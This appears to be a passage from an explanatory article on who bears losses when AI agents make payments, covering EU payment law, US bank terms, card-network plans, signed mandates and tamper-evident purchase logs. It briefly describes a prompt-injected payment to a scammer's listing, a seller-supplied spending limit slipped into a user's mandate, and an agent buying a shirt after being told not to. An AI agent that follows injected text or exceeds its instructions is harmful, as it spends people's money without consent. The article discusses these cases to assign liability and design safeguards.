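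Article 74 limits the customer's share of the loss to €50 when a means of payment is lost or stolen. The limit doesn't apply if the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with their security details. A bank might consider giving an agent a password grossly negligent, but the directive doesn't address this case. If the provider didn't require strong authentication, such as a fingerprint together with a registered phone, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. This could matter for an agent that pays when nobody is there to authenticate.

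Under Article 64, the injected payment was authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way they had agreed with the provider. Article 72 requires the provider to prove that the payment was authorised, and a log showing that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough. The customer would argue that they agreed to buy weather data, not to pay a scammer, while the provider would argue that the customer agreed to let the agent choose.

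The payment for the wrong licence counts as authorised. Article 76 allows a refund of some authorised payments that the seller started, if the customer hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect. A customer who set a $400 limit would have a weak case for recovering a $400 charge. Consumers can also cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but for digital content they usually lose this right once they agree to immediate access and acknowledge that doing so ends their right to cancel.

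Businesses may not have all these protections, because they can agree with their payment provider to drop several, including the €50 limit and the rule on proof. The refund duties don't help much when the operator pays from its own blockchain wallet, because no payment provider holds the money.

### The argument over who should pay

In the autumn of 2026, US banks tried to shift these losses to their customers. Wells Fargo changed its terms on 24 November. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new section of the terms also covers business banking. Citibank went further. Its terms hold customers responsible for everything an authorised outside agent does, even if the agent is hacked, according to the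 Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

The banks have a reasonable point that they may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the customer asked it to do, a problem panellists discussed at a banking conference in November. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it has worked out who is liable for their payments. Banks have another motive for limiting access, since they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

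Citibank's terms can't make a consumer pay for a theft that the law counts as unauthorised, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, doesn't let consumers sign away its protections. The terms could still discourage people from making valid claims, and they matter more to businesses, which lack these protections. *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that California is examining whether the banks are shifting losses unfairly. New York's financial regulator also wants to keep long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows, Pizzolato reported in June in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (2026).

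A New York enforcement attorney would make AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Providers can test and improve their models, and each improvement protects every customer. But an operator who expected a refund would have less reason to set limits. It's also unclear who counts as the provider when the operator combines one company's model with another's payment tool and writes the instructions itself. And if an instruction is as vague as "keep our price data fresh", the two sides could argue for months about whether the agent exceeded it.

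Card networks are concentrating on identification. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, said the key is to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. He also wants people to be able to refuse a purchase when an agent goes wrong. Umoh points out in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that an agent could still buy the wrong thing within its budget. Mastercard's plan would help show that the agent had permission, which could weaken the customer's claim. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

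Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays, for example the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. She cites as a precedent the change from magnetic stripes to chips on payment cards. Card networks made whichever side hadn't adopted chips bear certain counterfeit losses, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. A clear rule would also let insurers price the risk.

It's much harder to tell who could most cheaply have prevented an agent's bad decision than to check whether a shop had a chip reader. For the injected payment, the operator could have used an allowlist, the AI company could have trained a more resistant model, and a marketplace could have removed the hostile listing. Having a court compare the costs of these measures after every $400 loss would cost more than the loss itself. The proposal would work better as a few fixed rules, such as making whoever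 stored a stolen credential pay for its misuse.

Wagman doubts that the companies writing payment standards will agree on such rules, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. But the bankers' association, which expects little government action soon, suggests that the industry consider private network rules covering AI developers, sellers and banks. Card networks have made such rules work before, but AI developers would have to accept costs that they can now largely avoid through their terms.

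### What a signed mandate proves

If the operator's AP2 mandate allowed the agent to buy one licence for up to $400, the signature is good evidence that someone with the operator's key accepted those conditions and that nobody has changed them since. The signed mandate, the closed mandate and the receipts could together settle a dispute over whether the seller charged more than the agreed price.

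These records can also help the operator. If the mandate named three sellers and the payment went to a fourth, the credential provider missed a required check and approved a purchase it should have refused. The operator then has a claim against the provider, even if the operator would otherwise have borne the loss from the model's mistake.

A mandate can't prove that the operator understood the conditions, or that a thief hadn't copied the key. Wagman points out that a signature also can't show that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives. In the camera attack that Aviv and colleagues described, the user signed an $80 limit that came from the seller. The signature would be evidence against the user unless they had kept the original $50 request.

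Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives a simpler example. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the AI company has the instruction, and the payment company has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted a permission that the user gave weeks earlier, without seeing the instruction not to buy.

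Luitel would require five things: a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task; limits for that task; links between the companies' records; a check before each action; and records in which later changes can be detected. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents to record in real time what they do for users. It would also direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence connecting different companies' systems.

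### What the logs must contain

The operator doesn't have to wait for a standard to keep useful logs. For each purchase, they should contain enough to answer the five questions a buyer asks at a checkout:

| Check | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who is paid | The full address or account number, the seller's identity, and the allowlist in force at the time |
| How much | The seller's quote, the amount that left the wallet, the currency and units, and the limits in force |
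| For what | The agent's request, the listing it read, the order, the delivered file and the result of the delivery check |
| Whether it is needed | The operator's original instruction, the product list, the schedule and the stated purpose |
| Whether it is already paid for | The order number, the idempotency key, every attempt and reply, and the final blockchain record or receipt |

Every log entry for a purchase should include the time and that purchase's number, so that someone can follow the payment from instruction to delivery. The log also needs to show which versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy were in use, and when the operator granted or withdrew permission. It can include the model's explanation for the purchase, marked as unverified.

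As with the ledger, ordinary code should write the log, and the agent should have no access to it. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. The operator could still rewrite the whole chain, so it should also send the latest hash to an outside party each day. The log should never contain private keys or full card numbers.

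The EU deadline for reporting an unauthorised payment is 13 months, so it would be reasonable to keep the records for at least 14 months, and longer if a dispute is under way. If each purchase by the data-buying agent generated 100 kilobytes of records, the total would be 200 megabytes a day, or about 85 gigabytes over 14 months. Storing 85 gigabytes would cost about $1.70 a month at an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte a month.
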